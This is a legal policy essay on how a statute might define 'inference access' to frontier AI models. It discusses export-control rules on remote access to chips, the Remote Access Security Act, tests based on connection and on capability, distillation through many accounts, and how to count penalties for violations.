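Because caches are large, a host seldom keeps one for long after the answer. If the cache is gone when the customer sends a follow-up question, the software rebuilds it from the saved text of the conversation, and the customer notices at most a slower reply or a higher bill.

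The cache is therefore a poor basis for defining access. A customer who has not used the model for a week can still do so at any moment, even if no chip holds any trace of their last conversation. A minimum session length would be as easy to evade as a minimum time for holding weights, because a provider could keep deleting the cache and rebuilding it.

The cache matters for privacy because someone who has both it and the model weights can often reconstruct the conversation. A host that promises to keep no transcripts may therefore still hold the customer's words in another form.

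### Laws about handing things over

Many laws impose duties on those who hand something over, and the Supreme Court read one such law strictly in *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007). AT&T had a patent on a device for compressing recorded speech, and a computer with Windows installed could do what the patent described. Microsoft sent a master version of Windows, on a disk or by encrypted transmission, to foreign manufacturers, who made copies and installed them on computers they sold abroad.

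American patents do not normally apply abroad, but the Patent Act forbids supplying the components of a patented invention from the United States for assembly overseas. The Court held by seven votes to one that Microsoft had not done this. It reasoned that software in the abstract, apart from any disk or other medium, is like a blueprint and cannot be installed. Only a copy can be a component, and the foreign manufacturers had made the installed copies themselves. Justice Ginsburg accepted that copying software is easy but considered the step essential, and she left any loophole to Congress.

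The manufacturers in that case at least had a master copy. The French customer can only use a copy that somebody else has installed, without having either the software in the abstract or a copy of it. Laws about supplying components or importing articles do not cover that use. Getty's claim in London concerned weights that people in Britain could download, and it would have been much harder to bring over a model they could only query on a foreign server.

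US export control had the same gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. In 2009 it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also took the position that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, a company that answers the French customer's question exports no software.

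### An exemption for data that is only passing through

The same regulations contain a carefully written exemption for data in transit. Under section 734.18 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which BIS added in 2016, sending or storing technology or software is not an export if four conditions hold:

1. The data is unclassified.
2. It is encrypted end to end, so that nobody between the sender and the intended recipient has it in readable form or receives the means to decrypt it.
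3. The encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as effective.
4. Nobody deliberately stores the data in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The section adds that data in transit over the internet does not count as stored. If a router in Shanghai holds an encrypted design in transit, whether for a millisecond or a minute, the sender has therefore not exported it to China.

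Section 734.18 solves the problem of routers better than American copyright law does. The Fourth Circuit had to infer a protection for conduits from the words "transitory duration", and lawyers still disagree about how far it extends. Section 734.18 has no time limit to dispute or engineer around. It depends on facts that a company can arrange and an official can check, such as who has the key. Section 734.19 requires the same authorisation for passing on a key as for passing on the data, if the sender knows that the key will release the data. A similar rule in an AI statute would cover a thief who takes encrypted weights and gets the key months later.

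The exemption ends when inference begins, because the chips can work only on decrypted data. Suppose an American engineer asks a chatbot running in a French data centre about a controlled turbine design. The design is exempt while it crosses the Atlantic encrypted, but the engineer can no longer rely on the exemption once the host's equipment decrypts it in France. If the host is a separate company that holds the key, it may also be one of the third parties who must not have the key.

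### Renting what one cannot buy

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. In the House of Representatives, Bill Huizenga summed up the argument for closing this gap as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

H.R. 2683, whose text and debate appear in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department regulate "remote access", meaning a foreign person's access to a controlled item "through a network connection" from somewhere other than the item's location. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

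The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick's companion bill, listed in wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*, went to the same committee in December 2025. Neither bill appears to have moved since, and both face the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

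The definition is much broader than its supporters suggested. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text covers any foreign person, including the customer in France, who reaches chips in New York over the internet. Export law's "items" include software and technology as well as goods, so the definition could apply to a model on those chips. If the Secretary found that a model's use could pose a serious risk, a request to it from France, even for a recipe, would count as remote access. Officials could exempt such requests by regulation, but the definition does not require them to.

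The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for the Senate, and the rule took effect on November 19. It is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

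Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, a licence is required then, even though the chips have not moved, because export law already treats a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

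The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need about four years at full speed to perform the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model. The rule therefore covers many customers who only run models, as BIS intended.

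Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and work as a unified whole. Counting linked data centres together suits training, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. Inference is easier to divide, so a company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres, send each a tenth of its customers' questions, and apparently stay below the threshold everywhere.

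The law firm Wiley also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, which is understandable after companies were told in two opinions that cloud computing was outside the rules. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows the old position without entirely replacing it. The rule also formally removes the entry for model weights that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created, leaving export controls with a detailed rule on access to chips but no special entry for weights.

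### Five users

A definition of inference access could be based on the connection, which is the approach the Remote Access Security Act takes. Anyone whose equipment sends a frontier model an input over a network and receives the output would then have access. The definition could instead be based on the capability obtained, so that people would have access only if they got enough out of the model to do what the legislature fears, such as break into computers or build a rival model.

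Suppose a company wants to use mass querying to distill a frontier model without the developer's consent, training its own model on the answers. It opens 20,000 accounts under different names, and each receives two million tokens a month, about as much as a busy programmer might, for a total of 40 billion tokens a month.

| User | By connection | By capability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who asks for one recipe | Has access | No access |
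| A reseller with a million users of its own | Only the reseller has access | The reseller, and any user who gets a dangerous capability through it |
| An agent that acts for an unknown person | The company that operates the agent | The person who set the task, if anyone can find out who it is |
| The company with 20,000 accounts | 20,000 ordinary users | One user, if somebody can prove the link |
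| A host that can read its customer's session | Arguably has access, since its machines handle the input and the output | No access, unless it questions the model itself |

A connection test is simpler but gives poor results. It covers a request for a recipe but misses a reseller's million users, so a provider could avoid a duty to check its users by selling through an intermediary. A capability test identifies the right people, but a provider can rarely observe capability.

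Agents are a hard case under either test. The Ninth Circuit attributes access by Perplexity's shopping assistant to the user, an approach that works when the user has an account. But if an agent accepts tasks by email from anyone, the model's provider can identify only the agent's operator, who may know only the sender's email address.

An ordinary host can read the question, the answer and the cache while the model is running. The host did not ask the question, so it makes little sense to treat it as a user of the model. If it secretly copies the conversation, wiretap law is the better remedy. A host that can also read the weights holds them under the definition proposed earlier and has the corresponding duties.

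### Privacy, burden and enforcement

A capability test affects privacy because a provider has to scan users' questions to tell whether someone is getting help with an attack. To find the 20,000 accounts, it also has to compare payment details, timing and content across all of its customers. A state that required providers to scan every question would face the objection that the German judges raised to number-plate checks, even if the providers deleted the results at once. A connection test doesn't require reading the questions, but if access triggers an identity check, nobody can use the service anonymously. Users probably differ on which is worse. Someone asking about a medical symptom, for example, may mind the identity check more than an automatic filter.

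Another question is what a host may do with what it sees. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of its two sponsors, said it would give companies legal clarity. The bill would also give hosts a reason to read any sessions they can access.

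The June 2026 order aimed at foreign users of two Anthropic models cut off every customer for almost three weeks. Any rule that depends on who the user is will have this effect until providers can check identity, and small providers will take longest to build the checks.

**Enforcement.** Officials can find a data centre with 760 advanced chips and refuse to let it buy more, but an individual user can hide their location behind a relay server or borrow somebody else's account. A capability rule is even harder to enforce against a company that imitates a model from abroad, because the model's developer is the victim and the offender is outside the country. A bipartisan bill from October 2026 would have federal officials write guidance on such distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Guidance may be about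 as much as the law can usefully offer until somebody can reliably tell whether 20,000 accounts belong to 20,000 customers or to one.

These objections count against using either test alone. A statute can define access broadly, in a way that does not depend on whose equipment made the connection, and then attach duties only to the kinds of access that matter:

> A person has inference access to a frontier model if they can, directly or through another person or software, give the model an input or task and obtain the result without holding the weights. Storing, carrying or processing someone else's inputs and outputs on their instructions is not inference access.

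> A provider must verify a person's identity before giving them the ability to fine-tune the model, more than one billion tokens of output in 30 days, or a capability that the regulator has listed as dangerous. If the provider knows, or should know, that one person controls several accounts, those accounts count together. A reseller has the same duties towards its own users.

The billion-token figure is only an illustration. The person who wants a recipe has access but can stay anonymous. The reseller's users have access through the reseller, which must check any who want more than ordinary use. A company that runs an agent for strangers is also a reseller, and cannot offer them the listed capabilities without learning who they are. The 20,000 accounts each receive a five-hundredth of the limit, but together they receive 40 times the limit.

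The dental practice that fine-tunes a model on its appointment messages would have to prove its identity. That is a small burden for a paying customer, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so the rule does not seem overbroad in this case.

The weakest part of the definition is "should know". A provider that searches harder for linked accounts will find more of them and so have more duties, unless the regulator sets a minimum search for all providers. The list of dangerous capabilities will need updating, as it would in the definition of weights, but a provider can at least test its model against the list before release, so it will know whether the model has those capabilities even if it does not know who is using it.

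### One task, 500 calls

Suppose a statute sets a penalty of $1,000, and a provider gives an unidentified customer a listed capability. The customer asks an agent to find the flaws in a program. The agent calls the model 500 times because it sends back the results after each step and asks what to do next.

The provider owes $500,000 if each call counts as an access, but only $1,000 if access is counted per customer. The number of calls depends on how the agent is engineered. A version that took longer steps might do the same job in 50 calls, which would reduce the per-call penalty total to $50,000. Illinois faced the same problem in *Cothron* over a restaurant manager's repeated fingerprint scans, but an agent can make calls much faster than a person can scan a finger.

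The customer is also a bad unit. If a provider sells to a reseller without making sure that the reseller checks its users, the provider has one customer, however many people the reseller serves. The table compares the units, assuming that each person runs one 500-call task on a single day.

| Unit of violation | One person | 10,000 direct customers | A reseller with a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
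| Each call | $500,000 | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Each customer of the provider | $1,000 | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Each person with access, per day | $1,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |

Counting each person once a day gives the most sensible figures. The penalty does not change when an engineer rewrites the agent or a company adds an intermediary, and it grows if the provider continues the violation. A billion dollars for one day of a reseller's carelessness is still very large, so the statute should also set a maximum or let the judge award less, as the Illinois court thought its judges could.

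This unit would be too lenient for the company with 20,000 accounts, which counts as one person and would owe only $30,000 for a month of copying. Its penalty should instead depend on the number of tokens above the limit. At $1,000 per million, it would owe $39 million for its 39 billion excess tokens, though that money might be impossible to collect.
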